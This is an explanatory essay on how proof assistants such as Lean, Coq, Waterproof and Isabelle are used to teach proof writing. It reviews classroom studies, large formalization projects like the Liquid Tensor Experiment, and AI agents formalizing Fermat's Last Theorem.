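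Eighty students took part in the research. Of the 34 in the two classes with Waterproof, 16 completed at least five Waterproof exercises, and the researchers call these active users. The other 18 did fewer exercises or none. The remaining 46 students were in the five classes without Waterproof.

In the middle of the second week, everyone took a quiz on paper. It concerned two properties of real numbers, p and q. Students could assume that if p(x) holds, then at least one of two things is true: q(14) holds, or q(3) holds whenever q(x) fails. They had to prove that either p(x) fails or some real number y has property q.

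If p(x) fails, there is nothing to prove. Suppose p(x) holds. If q(14) holds, y = 14 works. If q(14) fails but q(x) holds, y = x works. If both fail, q(3) must hold, so y = 3 works. The researchers counted how often students wrote out such steps.

| Average per student | Model solution | Active users | Same classes, little or no use | Other classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Witnesses named | 3 | 2.31 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
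| Splits into cases | 3 | 1.44 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Cases announced | 6 | 4.31 | 3.12 | 2.78 |

The active users were clearly more explicit. Their teachers could be the reason, since both had worked a good deal with proof assistants, which had strongly influenced their teaching. But this is less likely because the students in those classes who hardly used Waterproof wrote much like students elsewhere. Self-selection is still possible, since careful students may have been more willing to try the software.

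Students who had done more Waterproof exercises got somewhat higher quiz grades, but the effect was not significant (p = 0.101). The researchers controlled for school mathematics grades and a pretest, and allowed for differences between teachers and degree programmes. School mathematics grades predicted quiz grades about twice as strongly as the number of exercises did. The pretest predicted almost nothing, probably because it covered material that nobody had yet learned, so it did little to correct for differences in ability.

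Otte and colleagues also found traces of Waterproof in students' handwritten final exams. One active user's proof, in Dutch, followed the software's English phrases almost sentence by sentence, including a bracketed remark that the chosen x belongs to the set A.

Students also seem to pick up bad habits from a program. According to *Waterproof Editor* (2026), an earlier comparison found that Waterproof users introduced variables and announced goals more often than other students, but were more likely to forget to check that a value belonged to the required set. The developers traced the omission to a specific aspect of the software and have since improved it. In the Utrecht quiz, active users made this check more often than the control group, an average of 0.94 times against 0.57. The earlier omission is some of the better evidence that the software itself changes how students write, because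 keenness might make users more careful in general but would not explain why they forgot one particular check.

### From Coq to a textbook proof

Waterproof makes the formal proof look like a written one. Sebastian Böhne and Christoph Kreitz considered that approach promising but expected it to take years to develop, so they tried to teach students how to move from formal proofs to textbook proofs instead. Their paper, *Learning how to Prove* (2018), describes a 2016 course in Hamburg where computer science students first learned to prove theorems in Coq and then had to write textbook proofs. In the exam, the students scored 78% for proving an arithmetic theorem in Coq and 53% for turning it into a textbook proof. They had already worked on the formal proof of that theorem, so finding an argument was not the main obstacle. They averaged 38% on a textbook proof written from scratch.

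For a second course, in Potsdam in 2017, Böhne and Kreitz put three stages between Coq and the textbook:

1. Students add a comment in ordinary language to every line of a finished Coq proof, describing exactly what the line changes.
2. They merge comments on similar steps and leave out trivial endings. When two cases are analogous, they write out only one and state precisely what changes in the other.
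3. They write the proof in prose, keeping the case structure of a Coq proof but giving only a short hint as the reason for each step.

Suppose the theorem is that if some object has property P or some object has property Q, then some object has P or Q. In the first stage, the student comments on both cases in full. In the second, the student writes up the case for P, then explains that the case for Q replaces P with Q and proves the right-hand side of the "or" instead of the left. In the third, the student no longer needs to start from a Coq proof.

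Böhne and Kreitz also deliberately reduced the feedback from each stage to the next, because students eventually have to manage without any. They reused two of the Hamburg tasks in the Potsdam exam.

| Exam task | Hamburg 2016 | Potsdam 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prove an arithmetic theorem in Coq | 78% | 84% |
| Write a textbook proof of the same theorem | 53% | 56% |
| Write a textbook proof from scratch | 38% | 53% |

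The improvement on the last task is encouraging but uncertain, because only nine students took the Potsdam exam, there was no control group, and the two courses were at different universities. Some students still could not begin a textbook proof, and not for lack of time, since they finished the exam early. Böhne and Kreitz conclude that teachers have "extremely underestimated" both the difficulty and the value of this transfer.

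A few students attributed the remaining gap to how the theorems were stated. Those in the exercises close to Coq were already in formal language or had an obvious translation into it, but some textbook theorems were not in formal language and were harder to translate. Böhne and Kreitz suggest more practice in translating theorems. An alignment theorist would need that practice even more than these students, because claims about agents or honesty seldom come with a formal statement.

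### Working without the prompts

Part of the difficulty may be that a proof assistant helps students to get going. An exploratory study by Hanna, Larvor and Yan, *Using the Proof Assistant Lean in Undergraduate Mathematics Classrooms* (2024), shows this closely. They observed three mathematics students proving in Lean that "not not P" implies P. The students, called Amir, Adam and Ava in the study, could all program, had attended an optional seminar of ten one-hour sessions, and had written about 30 Lean proofs each. Amir's finished proof, in current Lean syntax, is:

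```
import Mathlib

example (P : Prop) : ¬¬P → P := by
  intro dnp
  by_contra h
  apply dnp
  exact h
```

The first command assumes ¬¬P and names it `dnp`. The next begins a proof by contradiction by assuming ¬P, named `h`, and changing the goal to `False`. Here Amir got stuck and tried `by_contra` again to see what would happen. The new assumption, that `False` is not true, looked unhelpful, so Amir deleted the line. Amir then remembered that Lean defines ¬P as "P implies False", so ¬¬P means "¬P implies False". Applying `dnp` therefore changes the goal from `False` to ¬P, which `h` already provides.

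Ava instead split the proof into the cases where P is true and where P is false, as in a truth table. Hanna and colleagues conclude that Lean leaves room for creativity and that instant feedback "with no shame attached" encourages students to experiment. The study offers modest support for this, from three self-selected programmers who had already learned to prove this theorem on paper. The researchers did not test whether the students' paper proofs improved. Ava's truth table suggests that students also carry ideas from paper into Lean.

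On paper, Amir's second `by_contra` would have produced no response. Students at the University of Michigan had trouble with this difference in 2025, as Keenan, Kheterpal and colleagues (2026) report in *Hazel Prover*. Hazel Prover is a classroom proof assistant for proofs by induction about short programs. One example is a function, echo, that repeats every item in a list. To prove that it doubles the length of a list, a student has to work out, among other steps, that

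length(x :: x :: echo(xs)) = length(x :: echo(xs)) + 1,

where x :: xs means the list xs with x added at the front. In the first version of the software, students clicked on an expression and the program worked out what it became.

The students completed their homework, but 48% of those surveyed agreed that they could finish exercises by "clicking randomly". The class of 25 undergraduates did worse on almost every part of the written exam's induction question than any of the four previous classes, which had practised on paper. Many left the main step of the induction blank.

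The researchers then changed the software so that students had to type the result of each step, and the program only checked it. In the next course, 15% of students reported that random clicking worked, and scores on the same exam question returned to the earlier range. In the recorded sessions, students using the first version often undid correct steps, apparently for lack of confidence, while nobody in the second course deleted a step they had written out.

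The second course had 16 graduate students, who might have done better with either version. Keenan and colleagues reply that the graduate students were not much stronger on other problems common to both exams. The groups are too small to be sure, but the difference between the versions is a plausible explanation, because the first version did the steps for students that they later had to write in the exam.

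One of the Zurich students similarly credited Lean with teaching them to begin standard proofs almost automatically, and so expected to be faster in the exam. But the student spent most of the exam on algebra and sums, which in Lean they had left to `simp`, a tactic that simplifies expressions for the user.

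## Orsay and Johns Hopkins: courses that control what the software does for students

A student can get Lean to accept a proof without doing the mathematics, either by trying commands until one works or by calling a tactic that does the hard part. Teachers can remove the powerful tactics, but if they remove too many, students have to justify basic facts such as the commutativity of addition repeatedly. Patrick Massot at Orsay, near Paris, and Sina Hazratpour at Johns Hopkins University both rebuilt a course after an earlier version that used Lean disappointed them, and both had to decide how much Lean should do for students.

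### Guessing until the goal closes

Nearly half of the students surveyed about the first version of Hazel Prover said it was possible to finish an exercise by clicking at random. Keenan and colleagues cite an earlier classroom tool for which 21% of students said they could complete some exercises this way without understanding anything. Both figures are self-reported, and *ProofBuddy* (2023), which collects teachers' experiences with proof assistants, lists the difficulty of finding out how students actually use them as a known problem.

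In the Hazel logs from the first course, the average student backtracked 32.7 times over three proofs before using the induction hypothesis and only 7.1 times afterwards, so much of the guessing was probably about where to use the hypothesis. In the first proof, 44% of the students started a second induction inside the first, which did not help. That share fell to 28% in the next proof and to zero in the last. Students who clicked at random throughout would not have improved like this, so at least some students were learning from failed attempts.

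*Fail better* (2015) defends this kind of exploration. In TryLogic, an online logic tutorial, the teachers strictly limited automation, so the exercises stayed hard enough to require a strategy. The quick responses encouraged students to experiment. The only evidence for this is the author's impression. The author also had the impression that another teaching project, Logicamente, had done much more for the students who programmed it than for those who later used it.

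*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) describes sessions in which students change an axiom, see a theorem fail, and then strengthen an assumption until the theorem holds again. These students are guessing about mathematics, whereas a student who types `simp`, then `ring`, then `grind` is only guessing which tactic will work, and learns very little from a lucky guess.

Böhne and Kreitz call this formal hacking. Their Hamburg students scored high in Coq, reaching 100% on a theorem of propositional logic, and one objection was that formal hacking explained these scores. Böhne and Kreitz reply that the students had no automatic tactics, and that some theorems, especially those about natural numbers, would have taken far too many guesses. This is convincing for those theorems, but less so for the propositional one, where students probably had only a few commands to choose from.

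Böhne and Kreitz also replaced Coq's standard commands. To prove an "and" statement, a Coq user normally types `split`, which also works on some other goals. Their command `prove_and` is for proving an "and" statement, and `use_and` is for using one from the assumptions. Students therefore have to know whether they are proving an "and" statement or using one before they type anything.

### Massot's course at Orsay

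Massot's course takes 60 first-year students, described as good, from a double degree in mathematics and computer science. They have twelve two-hour computer labs in groups of 20, where they mostly prove facts about limits and continuity. Massot (2025) writes in *Teaching mathematics using Lean* that the course aims to help students read and write proofs better on paper. Its goals explicitly exclude type theory (the logic on which Lean is built), abstract logic and expert use of a proof assistant.

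For two years the students typed ordinary Lean. They liked it, but their paper proofs improved less than Massot had hoped. *Teaching Mathematics Using Lean and Controlled Natural Language* (Massot, 2024) describes Verbose Lean, an add-on the course adopted instead. Students write in a controlled natural language, a small set of English or French sentence patterns that Lean can process, similar to Waterproof's.

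One exercise is to prove that continuous functions preserve limits. If a sequence u converges to a and a function f is continuous at a, then f(u(k)) converges to f(a). Convergence means that for every δ > 0, all terms of u from some number N on are within δ of a. Continuity means that for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that f(x) is within ε of f(a) whenever x is within δ of a. Given ε, continuity provides a δ, and convergence provides an N for that δ, so f(u(k)) is within ε of f(a) from N on. For example, if f(x) = 3x, u(k) = a + 1/k and ε = 0.03, we can take δ = 0.01 and N = 100.

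In ordinary Lean, using Massot's notation for convergence and continuity but different names, the proof is:

```
example (f : ℝ → ℝ) (u : ℕ → ℝ) (a : ℝ)
    (hconv : u converges to a) (hcont : f is continuous at a) :
    (f ∘ u) converges to f a := by
  intro ε hε
  rcases hcont ε hε with ⟨δ, hδ, near⟩
  rcases hconv δ hδ with ⟨N, late⟩
  use N
  intro k hk
  suffices |u k - a| ≤ δ from near (u k) this
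  exact late k hk
```

In Verbose Lean it becomes:

```
Exercise "Continuous functions preserve limits"
  Given: (f : ℝ → ℝ) (u : ℕ → ℝ) (a : ℝ)
  Assume: (hconv : u converges to a) (hcont : f is continuous at a)
  Conclusion: (f ∘ u) converges to f a
Proof:
  Fix ε > 0
  By hcont applied to ε using that ε > 0 we get δ such that
    hδ : δ > 0 and near : ∀ x, |x - a| ≤ δ ⇒ |f x - f a| ≤ ε
  By hconv applied to δ using that δ > 0 we get N such that
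    late : ∀ k ≥ N, |u k - a| ≤ δ
  Let's prove that N works : ∀ k ≥ N, |f (u k) - f a| ≤ ε
  Fix k ≥ N
  By near applied to u k it suffices to prove |u k - a| ≤ δ
  We conclude by late applied to k using that k ≥ N
QED
```

The two proofs match step by step, but the ordinary one uses the facts `near` and `late` without displaying them, so a reader has to run it and look at the goal state to see them. The Verbose Lean proof contains both facts in full, and a student could copy it onto paper with few changes. Verbose Lean takes longer to type and is as rigid as any programming language. Massot accepts these drawbacks because it was meant to make the transfer to paper easier.

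Massot wants students to distinguish between stating a fact, proving it and using it. Mathematicians often write that there exists a δ with some property and then use δ on the next line, although they have only claimed that such a number exists. The student who reused k in the proof about odd numbers was careless about the same distinction. In Verbose Lean, the phrase "we get δ such that" picks the number and names it. Students also learn that fixing an ε is always safe, but that announcing a witness can leave a goal that is impossible to prove, as that student's witness did.

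Teachers choose which lemmas Verbose Lean may use without the student mentioning them. For example, it can deduce n ≥ N and n ≥ M from n ≥ max(N, M). Massot would like it to fill in exactly the steps a student may omit on paper, but finds this hard to specify because teachers are inconsistent about what they want to see. Verbose Lean sometimes requires more than a marker might. After proving the first half of a two-part claim, a student must announce the second half before taking any further step.

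The optional aids bring back the problem of guessing. A `help` command suggests next steps, although Massot did not see students rely on it constantly. Another feature suggests steps when the student clicks on parts of the goal state, and a student could do the whole continuity exercise by clicking. No students had used this feature by 2024, and the first version of Hazel Prover is a reason to be wary of it. Massot does leave some judgement to students, who may be offered both ε and ε/2, for example, and have to decide which is useful. Teachers can switch the aids off.

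Massot found that controlled language helped much more than expected, but he calls the evidence anecdotal and had not tried the approach with really weak students. Julien Narboux, a co-author of the survey by Tran Minh and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial in Strasbourg that assessed students on paper. Three groups used Verbose Lean and three used Deaduction, a point-and-click interface to Lean. Deaduction leaves no written proof, so comparing the two could help show whether writing the sentences matters.

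Heather Macbeth's course at Fordham University, The Mechanics of Proof, has a similar aim but doesn't use controlled language. Tran Minh and colleagues explain that students see each statement proved in ordinary prose and then in Lean, starting with simple calculations. In *A calculational intro to proof*, Macbeth (2023) concentrates on making the sequence of goal states follow the written proof, using custom tactics. Massot thinks this course has less need of controlled language because it involves more computation and less reasoning.

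### From half Lean to all Lean at Johns Hopkins

Hazratpour taught an introduction to proofs with pen and paper in autumn 2021, used Lean for the second half of the course in spring 2022, and taught it entirely in Lean in autumn 2022. *Formal Method in Teaching Introduction to Proofs with Lean* explains why the mixed version did not last. Students could already write proofs on paper when they started using Lean, so it did not help them create any. Most never became enthusiastic about it, slower students and those without programming experience did not enjoy it, and students got lost searching its libraries for lemmas.

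The all-Lean course had eight students in four teams, according to Johns Hopkins University's *Introduction to Proofs with Lean Proof Assistant (Fall 2022)* (2022). Hazratpour explained each topic informally for 20 to 30 minutes, often with sketches, and the class then formalized it together. The teams took turns suggesting the next line. Hazratpour typed it, explained any error and asked the next team. The Exeter teachers had also found it better to begin informally, but Hazratpour followed that order only within each lesson, not over the semester as a whole.

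Hazratpour saw a real risk that students would do their homework by letting a tactic such as `simp` or `tauto` produce a proof they did not understand. Students therefore had to first write an informal strategy in numbered steps, then a Lean proof with comments that referred to those steps. A student could still write the strategy last, but would at least have to work out what each part of the proof was for. Hazratpour also supplied the lemmas each exercise needed, so students did not have to search for them.

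Hazratpour reports that the class covered twice as much material as the pen-and-paper course, got much better grades and wrote clearer arguments, and that every student could choose a proof strategy based on the logical form of a statement. But the course also replaced the midterm exam with a formalization contest and the final with small projects, so the grades measured different things. The class had eight students, a teacher and two assistants, so each student also got far more attention than most students do.

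Hazratpour found Lean less useful for examples, counterexamples and concrete computations. Luke, the Imperial student who got lost in notation and never tried n = 6, needed practice with these.

### Nipkow's case for more practice

In *Teaching Semantics with a Proof Assistant* (2012), Nipkow set out to stop students from writing text that only looks like a proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had complained about exams in which students assumed what they had to prove, or filled pages with gibberish in the hope of saying something correct. Nipkow blames a lack of practice, and argues that proof assistants get students to practice a lot because the software is as addictive as video games. Motivated students take a rejected proof as an insult and keep trying until it passes.

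The course, at the Technical University of Munich, covered the semantics of programming languages, which describes mathematically what programs do. Its 15 to 20 students, mostly master's students, spent the first quarter of the semester learning the proof assistant Isabelle. They earned 88% of the homework points, which Nipkow calls unprecedented. But homework counted for 40% of the grade, and students could see whether a proof was complete before they handed it in, so the figure mainly reflects persistence. The exam did not involve Isabelle and is better evidence of learning. Its results were well above those of earlier years and of other theory courses, though Nipkow warns that the exams differed, since some were oral and others written.

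Nipkow welcomed the automation that Böhne and Kreitz had removed. His students already knew some logic and had come to learn semantics. When they believed that a step followed, they could call Sledgehammer, which passes the goal to external automatic provers. If it failed, they had to find an intermediate step or discover that they were wrong. Keenan and colleagues made a similar choice in Hazel Prover. It uses a computer algebra program to check algebra, because the students already know algebra, but requires them to work out how a program runs.

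Both courses automate what students can already do and leave them to do the work the course is meant to teach. By that rule, a newcomer to alignment theory with a mathematics degree can leave routine algebra to Lean, but should be warier of a tactic that finds the main construction.

Isabelle still took a lot of time. The only complaints about Nipkow's course were about the hours spent on homework, and students estimated that only the department's database course was more demanding. CMS Notes' *Teaching with Computer-Based Proof Assistants* (2022) reports similar difficulties from nine instructors who had taught with Lean. The main barriers seemed to be installing it and misreading its interface, and getting started was hard for anyone who had never programmed, including teachers. One instructor spent five of 35 class periods on Lean. Another found that weak students got nothing out of it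 "even when they get decent grades", which suggests that some had passed the checks without learning much. All nine planned to keep teaching with Lean.

One instructor expected that requiring students to submit homework in Lean would nearly eliminate copying, but this is no longer realistic now that AI systems write Lean proofs. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) says that teaching people to use a proof assistant is quite different from using one to teach mathematics without it becoming a distraction.

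### AI feedback on proofs in ordinary language

An AI system that could comment on proofs written in ordinary language would let students avoid the syntax altogether. Gohr and colleagues built one for first-year mathematics at Imperial. It can comment on clarity and half-finished ideas, and it can handle exercises in which students must first turn a described situation into a mathematical question, a step that a proof assistant cannot check.

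To test it, three experienced students wrote 65 solutions, some with deliberate mistakes. Human markers graded each solution twice, independently, from 0 to 5. The two grades were identical for only 32% of the solutions and within one point for 72%. Their correlation was 0.49, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

The researchers then gave the system's comments to other AI models, along with the question but not the student's solution, and asked them to infer a grade. With the best configuration, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the inferred grades correlated with the final human grades at 0.57 to 0.64, depending on which model inferred them. For the weakest of the 40 configurations, the correlation was about zero with one of those models.

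The comparison with 0.49 makes the AI system look better than it is. One of the researchers settled the final grades by reviewing every disagreement between the markers, so those grades were probably less noisy than a single marker's. The team had also used 32 of the questions while developing the system's instructions. The feedback was probably about as accurate as a human marker's, but the problems were fairly easy and markers often disagreed on them.

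On five harder or more unusual problems, GPT-4.1 failed every time, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 each did well on two. One problem was to show that infinitely many multiples of 6 are the sum of two primes. The submitted proof was short and correct. Every prime above 3 leaves remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6, so infinitely many primes must share one of these remainders. Adding 5 to each of those primes if the remainder is 1, or 7 if it is 5, gives infinitely many multiples of 6.

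GPT-4.1 responded that the proof had significant logical gaps. It suggested adding 3 to each of the infinitely many primes that leave remainder 3, but 3 is the only such prime, because all numbers with that remainder are multiples of 3. A student who followed this advice would have replaced a correct proof with a false one. o4-mini and GPT-5 both correctly described the proof as essentially complete, and newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes. But a student who cannot yet judge a proof will still find it hard to tell when a fluent comment on it is wrong.

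Gohr and colleagues suggest that future systems could combine the approaches, with an AI system translating the student's proof into Lean, which would check it. Someone would then have to check the translation. If the AI gave the second odd number its own letter while translating, Lean would accept the proof, and the student would not find out that they had reused k.

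## Mathlib and large formalization projects: students working on research

The exercises in these courses all had known solutions, and a patient teacher could have marked them by hand. Lean also lets beginners contribute to research, because project organisers can check a stranger's proof without trusting the stranger. More than fifty people worked on the Equational Theories Project, including some with no graduate training in mathematics.

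### How a blueprint divides the work

A blueprint is a plan for a formal proof, written in ordinary mathematical language. It contains the definitions, small lemmas and a proof sketch for each lemma. Lean projects usually write theirs with a tool by Massot and others, which links every item to its Lean code and draws a coloured graph of how the results depend on each other. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) explain that organisers use the graph to hand out tasks and see which are finished.

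The theorem from the Imperial interviews, that kn is abundant if n is perfect and k is greater than 1, would need only a short blueprint. One lemma would state that the divisors of n, each multiplied by k, add up to 2kn, and another that no multiple of k equals 1. In Lean, the second lemma starts out as:

```
lemma multiple_ne_one (k d : ℕ) (hk : 1 < k) : k * d ≠ 1 := by
  sorry
```

The `sorry` lets other people use the lemma before anyone has proved it. One volunteer can derive the theorem while another, who doesn't need to know what a perfect number is, proves the lemma. Trying to prove the lemma can also reveal mistakes in the plan. If the organiser had left out the assumption `hk`, the volunteer would find the lemma impossible to prove, since 1 × 1 = 1.

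Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, describe each `sorry` as a mathematical debt that the project must eventually repay but that holds no one up in the meantime. They point out that contributors no longer have to remember, or even understand, the context of the whole project. This lets beginners join in, but it is a drawback for training researchers, because whoever writes the blueprint decides what to define and which lemmas to state, while volunteers practise only the proving. An alignment theorist would probably learn more from writing the blueprint.

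### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

On 5 December 2020, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze challenged readers of Buzzard's blog to formalize a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The two were proposing to replace topological spaces, the standard setting for questions about continuity, with what they called condensed sets. For this to work in analysis over the real numbers, they needed to show that certain groups, written Extⁱ, are zero for every i ≥ 1. Roughly, Ext¹ describes the ways to build a larger object out of two given ones, and if it is zero, only the obvious way exists.

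In *Liquid tensor experiment*, Scholze wrote that being 99.9% sure of the theorem was not enough. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof and thought nobody else had dared to look at its details. As far as he knew, the study groups working through condensed mathematics around the world had all stopped short of it. Other mathematicians would use the theorem as a black box, so a mistake could go unnoticed. He also knew he could be very persuasive when wrong. He had twice received full marks for a wrong solution in selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and some top mathematicians had approved his proof of a famous conjecture before a fatal mistake turned up. A newcomer to alignment theory should expect that expert readers will sometimes approve their mistakes too.

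Johan Commelin, who went on to lead the project, hesitated at first because he was afraid of spending two years on it only for other mathematicians to shrug and say that Scholze had already proved the theorem (Quanta, 2021). He therefore asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the importance of the work.

The team reached its first milestone, a technical statement at the core of the proof, by June 2021. The Lean community's update *Liquid Tensor Experiment* describes how they divided up the rest. Scott Morrison defined Ext, Filippo Nuccio formalized the results about spaces of measures, and Riccardo Brasca and Adam Topaz proved the snake lemma, a basic tool for computing Ext groups. Everyone also needed to know that condensed abelian groups form an abelian category, a setting where these tools work. The team stated this with a `sorry`, started using it at once, and then split it into smaller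 claims for people to prove. They later had to change the definition of Ext to cover more complicated objects. Lean identified every proof that no longer worked, and the proofs that relied only on Ext's stated properties did not need to change.

They finished on 14 July 2022, just over 19 months after the challenge. The code had about 91,000 lines, with some 3,500 lemmas and theorems and 2,360 definitions, according to the thread where Commelin (2022, *blogpost*) shared a draft of the announcement. The draft lists 18 people who worked on the formalization and six more who gave technical help, but not which of them were students. Much of the work required graduate-level algebra, although Scholze had noted that the argument itself mostly used undergraduate mathematics.

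Scholze learned something about his own proof from the formalization. He had been "unable to keep all the objects in my 'RAM'" while he was looking for the proof, and he thought readers would have the same trouble. Commelin and Topaz quote his description of Lean as an assistant for navigating the thick jungle of the proof. The original argument also relied on a construction whose existence depends on unformalized results in homotopy theory. The team replaced it with an older, more explicit construction and a lemma that, to their knowledge, was not in the literature. So the people working on the formalization found some new mathematics while doing it.

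### The Equational Theories Project

Terence Tao and other mathematicians proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result in additive combinatorics, and Tao then invited volunteers to help formalize the proof. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) credits Tao's fame with attracting volunteers and popularizing Lean. The contributors spent much of the first few days settling how to express Shannon entropy in Lean. Tao posted lists of tasks on a forum and recorded by hand who claimed each one.

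The Equational Theories Project, which began in September 2024, was easier to join. It concerned magmas, which are sets with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements into one and need not obey any particular law. Participants took the 4,694 simplest laws, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and set out to determine for every pair whether the first implies the second.

Averaging, x ◇ y = (x + y)/2, shows how an example can prove that one law does not imply another. The order in which we average two numbers doesn't matter, so the commutative law holds. But (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 = 2, while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) = 1, so the associative law fails. Commutativity therefore does not imply associativity. Averaging also satisfies x ◇ x = x and violates x ◇ y = x. Neither of the two laws that hold implies either of the two that fail, so this one example refutes four implications.

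By 14 April 2025 the contributors had settled all 22,028,942 implications, of which about 37% were true. They proved or refuted roughly 600,000 directly in Lean, and programs outside Lean derived the rest by chaining implications and using a mirror symmetry between laws. Many of the refutations came from automatic searches, but some took a great deal of human effort. The hardest took several people several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

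Organisers posted tasks on GitHub, and contributors claimed them by leaving a comment. Software limited each task to one person at a time. Automated checks compiled each submitted proof and looked for forbidden axioms, and reviewers read it before it became part of the project. Bolan and colleagues explain that earlier online collaborations had needed moderators to check and integrate every contribution, which would have been impossible on this scale. They also report that many of the informal proofs had non-trivial errors.

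Formalization projects tend to credit people for particular results, so there is little record of what students did. One of the paper's 34 authors, Shreyas Srinivas, was a doctoral student. Bolan and colleagues write that the project's modest prerequisites allowed people without graduate training to contribute, as well as mathematicians who had never used a proof assistant. The range of difficulty may have mattered most for learning. If an idea failed on a hard implication, the contributor could try it on easier ones and soon find out where it worked. Contributors could also test a proposed finite counterexample in a web tool before writing any Lean. Beginners in alignment theory rarely get to make so many attempts and receive a clear answer to each.

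### What reviewers look for

When someone offers a proof to Mathlib, the kernel's acceptance is only the start. Suppose a student submitted the theorem `odd_times_odd`. Lean would accept it, but a reviewer would point out that Mathlib's own version, `Odd.mul`, isn't restricted to integers. It also covers polynomials, for instance. If we take 2x + 1 and 2x + 3 as two odd polynomials, their product is

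4x² + 8x + 3 = 2(2x² + 4x + 1) + 1,

which is odd as well. The student's proof never used anything special about the integers, and the same commands would prove this more general theorem. Lean would not have told the student so, because a theorem that is narrower than necessary is still correct.

People made comments like this in a discussion after the Liquid Tensor Experiment ended. The proof was complete, but the project's page still showed a red cross because a linter, a program that checks code quality, had found faults. Yakov Pechersky read its log and noticed that some lemmas had unused arguments. If an unused argument is an assumption, the lemma is true more generally than its author thought, as Luke at Imperial discovered about his theorem on greatest common divisors. Reid Barton reminded the others to move the reusable parts into Mathlib. Commelin wanted to keep a colleague's last-minute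 changes, which tidied up the statement of the main theorem, because he thought their readers would probably care more about the tidier statement than about the red cross.

Definitions need the closest attention. Commelin and Topaz note that if the team had been evil, they could have defined Ext so that it was always zero. The main theorem would then have been trivial, and Lean would have accepted it. An honest mistake could have had a similar effect. The theorem depends on several thousand definitions, most of them from Mathlib, which is too many for readers to check in practice. So the team added a folder of examples to show that the important ones behave as they should. One example proves that Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is ℤ/n, the integers modulo n. For n = 2, this group has two elements, so Ext can't always be zero. Such examples rule out many possible errors in a definition, though they don't prove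 that it is correct. An alignment theorist could test a definition of "agent" or "honest" the same way, by proving what it implies in a few cases where the answer is clear.

Experienced reviewers are as scarce for Mathlib as mentors are in AI safety. The slides *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment* report only 25 maintainers in 2022 and raise the question of whether their way of working can scale. One change described there affected 117 files, needed a lot of discussion before submission, and slowed down some proofs, which someone then had to fix.

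Mitchell Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that meeting Mathlib's standards is worth the effort and gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem, because people have to find the best way to state it and think about how others will reuse it. Taylor mostly has AI systems write Lean code, and so is not defending a personal habit. But this is one mathematician's judgement, and nobody has measured what new contributors learn from Mathlib's reviewers.

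### Proof as a social process

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that formal proofs could not earn the trust mathematicians place in ordinary ones. They were arguing against proving computer programs correct, but they started from mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem only after they have read its proof, explained it to colleagues, simplified it, generalised it and used the theorem in their own work, and it has survived all this. This depends on people wanting to read the proof, and formal proofs about programs are so long and boring that nobody will read them or pass them on. The three also pointed out that people's requirements for a program start out informal. Someone has to turn these requirements into a formal specification, and no proof can show that this step was right.

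Scholze's theorem is a good counterexample to the first part of the argument. The theorem was important and famous mathematicians had written an ordinary proof of it, but readers gave up before they reached the proof. Widespread use might not have exposed a mistake either, because people planned to rely on the theorem without studying the proof. Lean checked the proof, which the community had not managed to do. Granville also discusses accepted proofs that turned out to be fundamentally wrong.

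The project also had its own social process, in which people discussed the blueprint, simplified the argument and asked whether the definitions were the right ones. Commelin and Topaz argue that formalization separates explaining a proof from deciding whether to trust it, so readers can check the definitions and then choose how much of the proof to study. This is a convincing answer to the complaint that nobody reads formal proofs, but it does not answer the point about specifications. Commelin and Topaz accept that nobody can prove that a formal definition matches the idea in a mathematician's head, and their examples are meant to give readers good reasons to believe that it does.

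### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. A reviewer's question had exposed a gap in an earlier version, and repairing it took a year. Buzzard began a project to formalize a modern proof in Lean in 2024, with £1 million of public funding over five years. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's AI model Claude formalized a complete proof in 11 days.

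Anthropic explains that the agents failed at first because they lost track of the state of the project. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build Prove2Me, reports that the agents succeeded after they started using this platform, which lets humans and AI agents work in parallel on linked statements. Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements, much like a blueprint's, which the agents used to decide what to prove next.

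Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a formalization with 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, more than five times the size of Mathlib. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, while AI agents wrote the rest of the mathematics and Lean. The agents also reviewed each other's work. Before an agent started on a statement, others usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent noticed a false claim in another's plan, and the second agent checked, agreed and abandoned that approach.

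Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. He recalls in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own computer ran out of memory, and that he told the company he could not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled and passed comparator, the tool that checks whether the theorem matches a trusted statement. The trusted statement was Mathlib's own, which matters because a careless version that allows a, b and c to be zero is false.

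Nobody is going to read 13 million lines, so this proof is close to the kind that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had in mind. But the statement is short and mathematicians had already accepted the theorem, so people had little reason to doubt it. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard writes that he was 99.9% sure of the proof beforehand and that the formalization tells mathematicians essentially nothing new about the theorem. He finds the formalization exciting because the same methods could check current research, including papers that assume results "known to the experts".

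Buzzard had promised his funders only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, and Anthropic went further. He is still working on two other commitments, which are to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to produce a document that helps people explore the modern proof. Anthropic formalized an older proof, and says its code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. Its agents also relied on human work. They built on Mathlib, followed the Imperial project's blueprint for the opening step, and adapted 106 files from that project and an earlier one.

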